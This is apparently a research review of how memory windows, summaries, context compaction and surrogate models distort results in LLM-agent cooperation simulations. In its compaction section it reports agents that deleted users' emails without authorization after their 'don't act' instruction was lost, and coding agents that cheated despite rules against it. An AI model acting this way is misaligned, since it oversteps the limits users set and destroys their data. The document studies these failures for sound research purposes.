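The reward tables hint at what such a check would find. They report average rewards both with equal weight on every round and with each round weighted 1% less than the one before. Over 500 rounds, the second method puts 56% of the weight on the first 80 rounds, compared with 16% under equal weighting. In 17 of the 18 affected combinations, the reward gap between the 2-round and 80-round windows is smaller under the second method, though in a few it is only slightly smaller. The effect of the window appears to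 grow during the run, so a check on early rounds alone would understate it.

Three runs per condition are also very few, particularly at long windows. With a 40-round window, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. Three runs can produce those figures only if agents cooperated almost throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two, so the average describes none of the runs. Large, consistent falls in cooperation, such as GPT-OSS-20B's in the Prisoner's Dilemma, don't depend on a precise average, but many of the smaller contrasts do.

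### Why a longer record can lower cooperation

*The Memory Curse* offers the explanation that old defections keep provoking new ones. Suppose one agent defects by chance and the other retaliates. With a two-round window, the pair needs only two cooperative rounds to clear its record. With an 80-round window, both defections stay in the prompt for 80 rounds, and each further retaliation extends the bad record.

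The experimenters tested whether the content of the history or its length caused the drop in cooperation. In the Trust Game, they kept an 80-round history in the prompt but replaced the older rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. When only the latest two rounds were real, cooperation recovered substantially in the five models they tested. Cooperation recovered less when they kept more real rounds.

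This is good evidence that agents respond to what the record contains. It is weaker evidence that length has no effect of its own, because the replacement both removed real defections and added up to 78 rounds of false evidence that the partner was reliable. The false evidence alone would lead an agent that simply returns good treatment to cooperate more. A test with neutral filler of the same length would separate these two effects.

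The result matters for summary memories as well as windows. A summary that leaves out old defections because they seem unimportant may raise cooperation, even if every statement in it is true.

Shortening the history of only some agents can make them behave differently from the rest. In a Trust Game between two Llama-4-Scout-17B agents, the one that saw two rounds of history cooperated 28 points more often than the one that saw 80. A researcher who gives minor characters a short memory to save money may therefore be making them more cooperative than the other agents, which changes the population being studied.

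Large drops in cooperation were also more common when the models reasoned first. With reasoning, 15 of the 28 combinations lost more than 20 points of cooperation between the 2-round and 80-round windows. Without it, eight did, all from the two GPT-OSS models and Llama-4-Scout-17B. The most striking case was Llama-3.3-70B. With an 80-round history, it cooperated in 6.9% of Trust Game decisions when it reasoned first and in all of them when it didn't.

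But leaving out reasoning does not always help. GPT-OSS-20B's fall in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 71.5 points with or without it. Gemma-3-12B contributed in about half of its Public Goods decisions at 80 rounds when it reasoned, and in none when it answered directly. These results are a reason to test a window with the same reasoning setting as the main study, even though testing without reasoning would use fewer output tokens.

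Fine-tuning can easily change a model's sensitivity to history. In a further experiment, Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With an 80-round window, its cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. In the Trust Game, which was absent from the training data, it rose from 34.8% to 100%, and the decline with longer windows disappeared.

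The experimenters take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, but 98% of the selected examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. Either way, a modest change to the model's weights overturned the effect of the window, so a validation done on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### Summaries that keep every outcome

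Goodyear and colleagues had 18 copies of GPT-4o play a traffic game for 40 rounds. They compared showing agents full transcripts with showing them summaries that left out only the agents' own earlier replies.

The three-route version of the game is much like a group Prisoner's Dilemma. On each of two outer routes, a driver loses 210 points plus 10 for every driver on the route's congested segment. A third route crosses a bridge linking the two congested segments and avoids both fixed 210-point losses. If nine drivers take each outer route, everyone loses 300. A single driver who switches to the bridge loses only 190. But if all 18 use the bridge, each loses 360, and no driver can do better by switching alone, because they would lose 390 on an outer route.

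The equilibrium, where no driver gains by changing route alone, is therefore for everyone to take the bridge, and this is worse for every driver than the even split. When Goodyear and colleagues report that summaries bring agents "closer to equilibrium", the agents in this game are moving toward that worse outcome.

The history also varied in whether it showed everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and in whether it gave payoffs or regrets. A regret is how much more the agent would have earned on the best route that round. Together with the choice between transcript and summary, these options made eight versions. The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge.

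| What the history reports | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, own payoffs | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Own choices and payoffs | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Everyone's choices, own regrets | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Own choices and regrets | 17.52 | 17.71 |

If staying off the bridge counts as cooperating, the summary cut the cooperation rate from 74% to 40% in the first row and from 3% to 2% in the last. The change in the last row was probably small because cooperation had little room to fall, not because the summary was more faithful there. Agents in that row read each round that the bridge would have cost them less, and almost all of them had moved to it even without the summary.

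Agents with transcripts may not have been cooperating deliberately. Goodyear and colleagues read some of the replies and found that these agents often reacted only to the latest round and misjudged where the others would go. They may have stayed off the bridge out of confusion. Their payoffs were still generally higher than those of agents with summaries, so by the usual behavioural measure the summary made the group do worse.

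In the two-route version, which has no bridge, the same summary led to much higher payoffs for the group than transcripts did. The best outcome there is an even split, with nine drivers on each road. Agents given transcripts tended to crowd onto one road, leaving only about 15% of drivers on the other in a typical round. With summaries, that share was around 40%.

The averages in that game don't show the difference. When agents saw everyone's choices and their own payoffs, an average of 9.03 agents took the upper route with the transcript and 8.90 with the summary. Crowding onto the upper route in one round and the lower route in another produces the same average as an even split.

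The published uncertainties are hard to use. Goodyear and colleagues label them standard errors across runs, but the values for transcripts in the two-route game are about 7 agents. Each run's average must lie between 0 and 18, so with three or more runs the standard error cannot exceed 6.4. The figures probably describe the spread from round to round, and they don't show how precisely the averages are known. The paper also doesn't report the number of runs for the language-model agents.

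The summary also removed the agents' earlier replies and gathered the results into a single block of text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Testing a transcript with the replies deleted but the message structure intact would show which change mattered. If it was removing the replies, a researcher could drop the summary and still save most of the tokens by deleting old reasoning, but would then need to validate that deletion.

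### The same history in another format

Even a lossless summary has to use some format, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* tests the effect of format directly. Two copies of a model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and always saw the complete history, either as a table or as sentences, with or without added statistics such as each player's cooperation rate so far. The researchers ran each condition 30 times with each of four models.

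Replacing the table with sentences lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 6.2 points, a statistically significant difference. Replacing the table with sentences plus statistics raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation by 13.8 points, but this difference was not significant. The largest differences for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were 2.7 and 1.0 points, and neither was significant.

The difference between formats was statistically significant for GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini, yet an equivalence test would give more support for ignoring format with GPT-5.2. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, but its significance levels put bounds on the intervals if the tests were paired t-tests. For GPT-5.2, a significance level below 0.001 implies that the 90% interval ends at about 9 points or less, so the difference would pass an equivalence test (TOST) with a 10-point margin. For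 Gemini, none of the six comparisons between formats was significant after correction for multiple testing, which implies a standard error of at least 4.9 points for the 13.8-point difference. Its 90% interval must then extend to at least 22 points, so the Gemini runs could not establish equivalence at any smaller margin and do not rule out a large effect.

The small differences for DeepSeek look more reassuring, but a ten-round game leaves little time for a change of format to affect play. All four formats also contained the whole history, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a summary leaves something out. It measures the effect of reformatting the history, which almost every summary memory does even before it discards anything.

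The effect of the format can depend on the opponent. The researchers also had each model play four scripted opponents, such as one that copies its partner's last move. The format change that moved Gemini's cooperation by 13.8 points shifted it by only 1.8 points on average against these opponents. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same change had a larger effect against scripted opponents (8.9 points) than between two copies of the model (2.5). Scripted opponents need no model calls, but testing only against them would have understated the format's effect for Gemini and overstated it for Claude Haiku 4.5.

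Format can matter far more in other parts of the prompt. When the researchers rewrote a short description of the agent's personality as a bulleted list with nearly the same content, GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. A shortcut that condenses the instructions along with the history could therefore cause a large change unrelated to memory. The safest design changes only the history and keeps the rest of the prompt word for word.

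The same paper compares window lengths in a simulated social network where 100 agents post and reply about AI regulation for 15 rounds. In three of the four models, lengthening the window from two rounds to four made agents interact more with others who shared their views. The researchers measured this with an index that is zero when agents mix as they would by chance and one when they interact only with their own side. The index rose by 0.063 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.080 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.092 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

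For GPT-5.2, the outcome changed by −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.018. This interval is narrow enough that the two windows would have counted as equivalent for that model and outcome if the researchers had set a margin of 0.05 in advance. For the other three models, the change was clearly larger than zero.

### Written summaries of past episodes

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tested summaries that leave out most of what happened. Two characters, usually both played by language models, met in 40 consecutive episodes. Each episode had a new scenario and gave each character a private goal, such as persuading the other to donate to a charity. The agents received earlier episodes as either full transcripts or summaries of 200 to 300 words each. Each summary covered the course of the episode, any negotiation techniques that worked, and what the character had learned about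 the other.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all became worse at achieving their goals as the episodes went on when they saw full transcripts, and GPT-4o declined most. When they saw summaries instead, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept near-perfect scores throughout, and Llama 3.1 declined much less. These scores measure goal completion on a scale of 0 to 10 and can't substitute for a cooperation rate, because a character who persuades a friend to make repeated donations scores well regardless of the effect on the friend.

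Goal completion gives a standard independent of the baseline, like the one Fontana and colleagues had for Llama 2. By that standard, the problem came from the full history. Goel and Zhu found that agents with long transcripts confused the current scenario with earlier ones and sometimes pursued an old goal.

They also recognized that most of their scenarios could be solved without remembering anything. Discarding information barely affects scores in such scenarios, so good scores with summaries are weak evidence of what the summaries preserved. They therefore wrote five harder scenarios that depended on earlier episodes. In these, goal completion fell sharply for every model they tested, while human players performed as well as before.

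They report the harder scenarios only for agents with summaries. The models may have failed because the summaries left out necessary facts, or because the models could not use facts that the summaries kept. Running the same five scenarios with full transcripts would have distinguished the two. A cooperation study can include the same check by adding a late event whose right response depends on an early one, such as a partner asking for the return of a favour, and running it with both summaries and full transcripts.

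The scoring is another concern, because GPT-4 graded the episodes and Goel and Zhu noticed that it gave too much credit for believable behaviour late in the sequence, when the context had grown long. They added eight checks and subtracted 5 points from the believability score for each one failed. The checks were also imperfect. On one meant to catch characters reciting their private goals, a human reader failed 17 of 50 episodes that GPT-4 had passed. A grader that becomes more lenient as contexts grow would favour full transcripts over summaries, so this bias would make the advantage of summaries look smaller than it is. In another study, the same bias could create or conceal a difference.

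### Direction and dependence on the model

In *The Memory Curse*, shortened histories raised cooperation in most of the cases where they had any effect, but in the three-route traffic game, condensed histories lowered it. The two results are compatible because the shortcuts removed different things. A window of recent history leaves out old defections, which gives agents less to retaliate against. Goodyear's summary kept every outcome but removed the agents' earlier thoughts about them, which may have made it easier for agents to see that the selfish route had the highest payoff.

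If this is right, the direction of the error depends on what the shortcut discards and on whether playing better individually helps or harms the group. This is still a conjecture because the two experiments used different models and games. A fairly small experiment could check it by testing a window and a summary on the same model in the same game.

The evidence that models differ is stronger, because *The Memory Curse* tested seven models under identical conditions. Size does not predict which ones are affected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B lost 71.5 points between the shortest and longest windows compared above, while GPT-OSS-120B lost none. In the Public Goods Game, the larger model lost more (71 points versus 38). Llama-3.3-70B was unaffected in three games and lost 44 points in the fourth.

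There is no standard correction for results from a ten-round window, and a window that passes a check in one game may still distort results in another. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma whether it saw 10 rounds of history or 80. In the Trust Game, its cooperation rate was 58% with the shorter window and 7% with the longer one.

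## Comparing single decisions under full and compressed context

A matched-context test examines one decision at a time. The researcher picks a point in a recorded run and asks the model for its next action twice, once with the full history and once with the compressed history. Neither answer affects the run. Whole-run comparisons can show that a shortcut changed cooperation, but not which decisions it changed, and each data point requires another run.

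### How the test works

1. Record a baseline run, including every prompt and reply.
2. Choose a decision point, such as one agent's move in round 200.
3. Build two contexts for that decision. One holds the complete history, and the other holds what the agent would see under the shortcut. Keep everything else, from the instructions to the final question, word for word the same.
4. Sample many next actions under each context, with the same settings as the main study.
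5. Compare the two sets of actions, and repeat at other decision points.

The usual measure of the gap is the total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q over the possible actions a, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Suppose the model cooperates with probability 0.90 under the full history and 0.84 under a summary. The probabilities of cooperating and defecting each differ by 0.06, so the distance is half of 0.12, or 0.06. A distance of 0 means the action probabilities are the same in both contexts, and a distance of 1 means the two contexts never lead to the same action.

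As with the gap between average cooperation curves, sampling noise inflates this distance. If the model cooperates with probability 0.90 under both contexts, two sets of 24 samples still differ by about 0.07 on average, which is more than the gap in the example. With ten equally likely actions, noise alone produces a distance of about a third. A simple correction is to draw a second set of samples under the full history, measure its distance from the first set, and subtract that from the distance between full and compressed. This subtracts too much when the true gap is large, because noise then lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. A choice between two actions allows an exact correction for the squared gap. If p and q are the observed cooperation rates in n samples each, the average value of

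(p − q)² − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (n − 1)

is the true squared difference.

The distance also doesn't show whether cooperation rose or fell, so researchers should report it with the average change in cooperation, just as Singh's standard for compressed models pairs churn with the net difference. When actions are amounts, the distance doesn't reflect how far apart they are. In GovSim, catches of 11 and 20 tons count as equally different from a catch of 10, so researchers should compare average catches too.

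The test costs much less than running the simulation again. At the cached prices used earlier for Claude Fable 5.1, 24 samples in the final round cost about $5 in history input, compared with $187 for another baseline run. But establishing equivalence within a 5-point margin at a single decision takes about 617 samples per context when the cooperation rate is near 0.90. A 500-round run with ten agents contains 5,000 decision points, and it is usually better to spread the samples over many of them and over several runs, because decisions from the same run are not independent.

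### What a summary did to an agent's next action

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to AppWorld, a benchmark in which a single agent runs errands by sending commands to simulated phone, payment and music apps. MiniMax-M3 both acted as the agent and wrote the summaries. Each summary combined the previous one with the interactions since then.

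The researchers built four contexts for each decision. All four ended with the same recorded steps and differed only in how they presented what came before. The researchers sampled 24 next actions under each context, without executing any of them, and compared the main command in each answer. The table gives the average distances, corrected for noise.

| What came before the shared steps | Distance from full history |
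|---|---|
| Full history | (reference) |
| Old summary, then the newer interactions verbatim | 0.149 |
| Updated summary that condenses the newer interactions | 0.233 |
| Old summary, with the newer interactions left out | 0.289 |

Leaving out the newer interactions added 0.140 to the distance, and condensing them added 0.084. By this rough measure, the summary lost 60% of the influence those interactions had when the agent could read them verbatim. The distances measure only how much the next command changed, and a different command isn't necessarily worse.

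The researchers also examined the last decision of a task, where the agent should declare it finished. They drew ten samples per context and limited the compressed histories to about 2,000 tokens. The agent stopped in 66.6% of samples with the full history but only 44.6% with a summary. Simple truncation, which drops the oldest turns, changed the rate about half as much in the opposite direction, raising it to 77.2%.

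Min and colleagues suggest that an agent can tell from a verbatim history where it is in a sequence of steps, while a summary turns the sequence into a list of facts and plans. They acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate this from other causes, such as missing information or errors in the summary about the agent's progress.

Even with the full history, the agent carried on in a third of samples, so one answer per context is not enough.

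Results from one kind of decision may not hold for the whole task. At the stopping decision, truncation stayed closer to the full history than the summary did. But under the tightest limit on history length, agents with truncated histories completed 42.2% of tasks, compared with 72.8% for agents with summaries. A researcher who had tested only the stopping decision would have picked the worse shortcut. A cooperation study should therefore sample decisions from early and late rounds, and from both calm periods and conflicts.

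Min and colleagues also tested short continuations, which fall between a single decision and a whole run. At 590 points where compaction had occurred, they restored the apps to their recorded state and let the agent take up to five real steps, with and without the new summary. The summary led to about 11 more failed commands per 100 at the first step, and from the second step onward the agent also repeated earlier commands noticeably more often.

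They then used such comparisons to improve the instructions for writing summaries. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the improved instructions raised the share of completed tasks from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% for full histories. The gain was much larger for another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which completed 46.1% of tasks with the original instructions, 84.5% with the improved ones, and 82.7% with full histories. A validation done with one set of summary instructions may therefore not hold for another.

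### Rules that disappear from summaries

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied side constraints, which are instructions that limit how an agent may carry out a task but have little to do with finishing it. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." When the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorize any deletions.

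The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of these (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

Losing the rule explains only part of this result. In at least one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. The contexts before and after compaction also differed because the message to continue was sent only after compaction. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of that message, so they are not 100 independent trials.

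Their larger experiment is much closer to a matched-context test. They put an instruction at the start of a long history, compressed the history, and asked a question with two possible answers, only one of which followed the instruction. On average, the compression methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none, as expected, because the instruction came at the start.

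Wang and colleagues also asked the question under a full history without the instruction, and under a compressed history with the instruction added back at the end. These two controls put the result on a scale:

(compressed − never given) / (restored − never given)

Each term is the share of answers that follow the instruction. The score is 0 if the agent behaves as if it never received the instruction, and 1 if it does as well as when the instruction is restored. The score is more informative than the raw share because some agents would choose the permitted answer even without the instruction.

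They tested a remedy in which a small model read each user message and kept a separate list of instructions, which they attached to the summary. This raised the share of answers that followed the instruction from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%.

### Costs that completion scores miss

An agent that loses information may still finish its task by looking the information up again. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, measured this in a simulated planning problem. The agent had 24 turns to complete ten tasks with hidden constraints and could query the environment about tasks and resources. Liu compared giving the agent the full history with giving it only the most recent turns, which cut the history to a fifth of its length.

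In the harder version of the problem, GPT-5.5 completed 80% of tasks with the full history and 85% with the window. This difference was not significant, but its 95% interval ran from −6 to +21 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that completion was equivalent. The difference in the average number of queries was far clearer, rising from 21.0 with the full history to 63.9 with the window.

For another model, DeepSeek, Liu put specific facts back into the shortened context. Restoring facts that the agent could have queried cut its tool calls (queries and task attempts) from 72.9 to 35.8 and raised completion from 66% to 80%. Restoring facts that the agent could not look up because they existed only in the history, such as how often a task had failed, raised completion to 78% but reduced tool calls only to 69.0.

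The agent did not make the extra queries in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it can look at objects again. But it completed only 10% of those tasks even with the full history, so this result is weak evidence that the window did no harm.

### Why some benchmarks show little harm

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested compaction on long coding and research tasks, varying the threshold that triggers it from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to the threshold. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, it scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

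The experiment covered only three PaperBench papers, with two runs per task and setting, so the stable scores are far from demonstrating equivalence. It also compared early with late compaction, and most runs at the highest threshold still compacted at least once.

The summaries lost information even where scores held up. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. But the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

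The same researchers also studied 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. Summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements for what to build but about 36% of instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of users' instructions, far more than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. Part of the gap may be because many of the instructions in the real sessions described the product itself, while Wang and colleagues inserted rules that had little to do with the surrounding conversation.

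These results can all be right because the effect of losing information depends on where else that information exists. An agent that has written half a program can reread its files, so a poor summary may hardly affect its score. In Liu's planning problem, the agent could recover part of what it had lost by making more queries. The rule about emails existed only in the conversation, so once it was lost, the agent could not learn from the mailbox that it needed permission. The results also depend on the outcome measure, since a completion score barely changes when an agent breaks a rule or makes forty extra queries.

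### When two histories produce the same summary

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, a paper on storing old context in a reusable form, give a short argument for why some losses can't be repaired. Let C(H) be the compressed version of a history H. If two different histories H₁ and H₂ have the same compressed version,

C(H₁) = C(H₂),

an agent that sees only this version cannot treat them differently, however capable it is.

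Suppose a partner betrayed the agent in H₂ but not in H₁, and the summary mentions no betrayal in either case. Given the full history, the agent would cooperate with probability 0.90 after H₁ and 0.20 after H₂. Given only the summary, it must cooperate with the same probability after both, so its error is at least 0.35 in one of the two cases. In general, the larger of the two errors is at least half the total variation distance between the agent's behaviour under the two full histories.

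Researchers can measure that distance before they design a summary by copying a recorded history, removing the betrayal and everything that refers to it, and sampling next actions under both full histories. If the model acts the same way under both, omitting the betrayal from a summary should do no harm at that decision. If the distance is large, the summary has to keep the event. The same check works for a promise or an unpaid debt.

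The argument matters less for simple records of play than for conversations, which can't be recorded as compactly. In a 500-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both players' moves fit into 1,000 letters, so a compact record can keep every move.

Tirmazi and colleagues derived a precise limit on how short a compacted context can be. They treat compaction as a message that one party must write before another party receives a question. The smallest summary that can answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let the second party answer them at that rate. This limit applies to a single compaction, which is the most favourable case.

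Practical summaries can fall well short of this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. Answers based on its summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. Telling a summarizer what kind of question to expect, such as whether a partner has kept its promises, may therefore not be enough to preserve the information needed to answer it.

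An agent may not use information even when the summary keeps it. In two sessions, the agent deleted emails although the summary still contained the rule. A matched-context test detects both this failure and failures caused by missing information, while reading the summary reveals only what is missing.

### Applying the test to cooperation

These experiments mostly used single agents at work tasks, so applying their results to cooperation is an inference. In GovSim, the environment reports the fish stock and everyone's catches each month, so an agent can recover from forgetting last month's figures. A promise to fish less next month exists only in the conversation, like the rule about emails. A summary might therefore preserve the survival rate in groups that respond mainly to the stock, but distort it in groups that rely on promises. If the simulation repeats the general instructions in every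 prompt, they are less likely to be lost than in the email experiment.

The main advantage of a matched-context test, besides using less compute, is that it can show what caused a change. If cooperation falls under a summary, the researcher can put one item back at a time, as Liu did, and see which one returns cooperation to its full-context level. The researcher can also use Wang and colleagues' scale, replacing the instruction with a past betrayal. The controls would be a full history without the betrayal and a summary with the betrayal added back.

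Decision points from baseline runs cover only situations that agents with full histories reached. Agents using the shortcut may reach different situations, such as a long feud that full-history agents would have settled. Saving complete transcripts of some shortcut runs solves part of this problem, because the researcher can then build both the full and compressed contexts for decisions in those runs.

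The test still can't detect effects that pass through other agents. A summary may leave an agent's next catch unchanged but make its next message less friendly, and the test doesn't measure how the others would respond. Small shifts can also matter more in a group than for one agent. If ten agents decide independently and each cooperates with probability 0.90, about 35% of rounds have no defections. At 0.84, about 17% do. If a single defection is enough to start retaliation, that 0.06 difference could change the whole run. The test also doesn't measure whether such small errors grow or fade over later rounds.

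## Replacing language-model agents with cheaper models

Replacing an agent with a surrogate can save far more computation than shortening its history, because the simulation no longer calls the language model for that agent. It also discards more of the full simulation, so researchers have to check both the surrogate's individual decisions and what happens when many surrogates interact.

### How to make a surrogate agent

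The researcher lists the features of a situation that might affect a decision, such as the fish stock or the partner's last move, and writes prompts covering a grid of their values. The language model answers each prompt several times. The researcher then fits a small model to the answers, often a logistic function:

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature, and fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that make the recorded answers most probable. The researcher then runs the fitted agents in the same environment and compares an outcome that wasn't used in the fitting with the same outcome in the baseline run. If the researcher had adjusted the weights to reproduce the group's cooperation rate, a matching rate would not show that the fitted agents behave like the language-model agents.

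When there are few possible situations, a table can replace the fitted function. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) does this for agents that try to settle on a shared word. The researchers recorded the probability that the language model gave to each word for each state of an agent's memory, and the simulated agents sampled from those probabilities. A table would be easy to build for a Prisoner's Dilemma with a three-round window, which has only 64 full histories, but a ten-round window has more than a million. The method also requires agents that answer directly, because the probability of a reply's first word is a poor guide to a decision that follows several sentences of reasoning.

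Surrogates should sample their actions too. *APS* (2026), a paper on simulating very large populations, includes a neural-network surrogate that always takes the most likely option. If the language model cooperates 90% of the time in some situation, this kind of surrogate always cooperates there, so the simulation loses the occasional defections that might start a feud.

A surrogate depends on the prompt used to generate its training data. According to *APS*, a new model, prompt format or population generally requires new answers and retraining. The same applies to treatments that change the prompt. Piatti and colleagues raised survival in GovSim by adding one sentence to the agents' memory. A surrogate whose only inputs are the stock and past catches would show no effect from that sentence unless the researcher fitted separate versions with and without it.

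### The twelve-parameter household

Itkin replaced the GPT agents in EconAgent, a published simulation whose markets he rewrote in code, with twelve-parameter households. The households use one function for working and another for consuming, each with a constant and five weights. Three of the weights apply to facts about the household, one to the interest rate, and one to a price signal that all households share.

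The main test was whether the surrogates reproduced the Phillips curve, a negative relation between unemployment and inflation. EconAgent's published correlation is −0.619, and the surrogates, which were not fitted to that correlation, produced −0.569 ± 0.138.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the decisions behind it appear to come from a hand-written rule, not a language model. The rule makes households work more when the price signal rises. The result shows that the fitting procedure can recover a known behaviour and that this behaviour produces the correlation, since a rule without it produced almost no correlation.

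Itkin then fitted surrogates to DeepSeek's answers to four versions of the prompt. The table gives the resulting correlations in a population of 100 households.

| | Plain wording of inflation | Amplified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | −0.43 ± 0.18 | +0.04 ± 0.21 |
| Model reasons first | −0.73 ± 0.10 | −0.66 ± 0.12 |

One of the four comes close to the published value, but related models given a reasoning prompt produced −0.78 and −0.84. Itkin concludes that no configuration reliably reproduces the published value. The surrogates' correlation also varied with population size. With the hand-written rule, it strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, so a match at one size is weak evidence of a match at another.

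He also varied the number of features and the number of recorded decisions. With fewer than four features, the error stayed above his tolerance however many decisions he added. With four, one to two thousand decisions were enough to bring it within tolerance. A cooperation surrogate with no input for past betrayals would probably have the same problem, and collecting more answers would not fix it.

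### Outcomes that any behaviour would produce

EconAgent's other well-known result is that it reproduces Okun's law, a negative relation between unemployment and output, with a published correlation of −0.918. Itkin replaced the households with ones that decide whether to work by tossing a coin, and the correlation was −0.998. Output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many households work, so the relation appears whatever they decide. He therefore rejects Okun's law as a test of the surrogate.

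Cooperation studies can also use this behaviour-free screen, which needs no model calls. In the three-player Public Goods Game described earlier, the pool grows by half, so if c players contribute, the group earns 3 + c/2 points. Contributions and group earnings are therefore perfectly correlated even if everyone plays at random, and a surrogate can reproduce this correlation just by computing the payoffs correctly.

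A stricter screen uses agents that cooperate at random at the baseline's average rate. These agents match the baseline's cooperation rate by construction, so matching it does not show that a surrogate has captured how agents respond to each other. That can be tested only on outcomes the random agents get wrong, such as how often one defection follows another.

### What agents perceive and remember

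For surrogates that treat a population as copies of its average member, Itkin proposes a rule for predicting how the error changes with the number of agents, N. If all agents see the same signal, such as a national inflation rate, their individual deviations average out and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If each community sees its own signal, its members deviate together, so the error shrinks only as the number of communities grows. If agents react to their neighbours, the error depends on the structure of the network.

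He tested the rule on the two functions fitted to DeepSeek's answers. All five predictions held for consumption, but two failed for work. The rule predicted that when each household misread the signal independently, the error would keep shrinking as the population grew, but it stayed at 0.018 from 100 households to 3,200. The rule also predicted that raising the number of communities from 5 to 80 would cut the error to a quarter, but the error only about halved.

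Itkin traced both failures to the curved shape of the work response, though only after seeing the results. Suppose a household works with probability 0.95 when it reads the signal correctly, 0.97 when it reads it too high and 0.85 when it reads it too low. If half the households err in each direction, the misreadings cancel but the responses average 0.91. A surrogate that uses the average signal predicts 0.95, and adding households doesn't close the gap. If m₁ is this gap and v₁ is the variance of one household's deviation, the error stops improving at a population of about

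N* = v₁ / m₁²

This comes to about 29 households for the work decision and 25,000 for consumption. In a wider test, the rule's three central predictions held for 12 of 13 sets of answers from models by five companies.

The rule gives little reason to trust these replacements in simulations of cooperation. Five agents sharing a lake are too few for their deviations to average out. Partners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma react to each other and to a long history, which is the hardest combination in Itkin's scheme.

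Most of Itkin's targets are not cooperation games either. They include epidemics, social media and the spread of a party invitation. The closest is a congestion game in which commuters choose between two routes. The surrogates' average travel time settled 4.7% above the equilibrium, within the 10% band that the original study reported for most models. Although the average matched, individual surrogates showed little of the reluctance to change route found in the original study. Itkin used a different language model, which may explain the difference in behaviour.

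He also measured how much past interactions weigh on DeepSeek's opinions, by giving it controlled histories and fitting

change in opinion ≈ Σ K(τ) · (opinion met τ rounds ago − own opinion)

The weight K was 0.27 for the current interaction. The weight on earlier interactions totaled 47% of that and was concentrated in the most recent few, with none on older ones, so a surrogate for these opinions needs only a short memory. A surrogate for retaliation may need a longer one, because in *The Memory Curse* cooperation often kept falling as the memory window grew from 40 rounds to 80.

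Archetype agents depend on similar averaging. AgentTorch, a framework for simulations with millions of agents, uses one archetype per demographic group. In a COVID-19 model of New York City, this worked for decisions about isolating, which respond to city-wide information. Itkin found that the error shrank as he used more groups. Infection, however, spreads through personal contacts, and a surrogate that mixed everyone together overestimated the epidemic's peak. In a cooperation study, two agents of the same age and occupation may have had very different partners, so the groups would have to reflect agents' histories as well as their demographics.

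### Better predictions of agents, worse forecasts of groups

Researchers usually choose a surrogate by how well it predicts single decisions, which can be misleading. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) reanalysed 9,455 published runs in which 32 agents on a network repeatedly agreed or disagreed with a statement. Surrogates given past opinions predicted an agent's next opinion better than surrogates without them in 15 of 16 combinations of model, question type and test setting, but their forecasts of the group on new questions were no better. The 95% interval allows an improvement of at most a quarter of a percentage point in the forecast share of agents who agree.

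In one case, the ranking reversed completely. The table shows results for Llama on subjective questions, where neither the questions nor the networks appeared in the fitting data. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the surrogate assigns less probability to what the agent did.

| What the surrogate knows about others | Log loss for the next opinion | Error in the share who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.224 | 8.6 points |
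| The population's average opinion | 0.183 | 21.1 points |
| The average and each neighbour's opinion | 0.145 | 26.6 points |

Itkin picked this case because the reversal was so clear. Across all four models, knowing neighbours' opinions improved group forecasts on new questions, so the table does not show the usual result.

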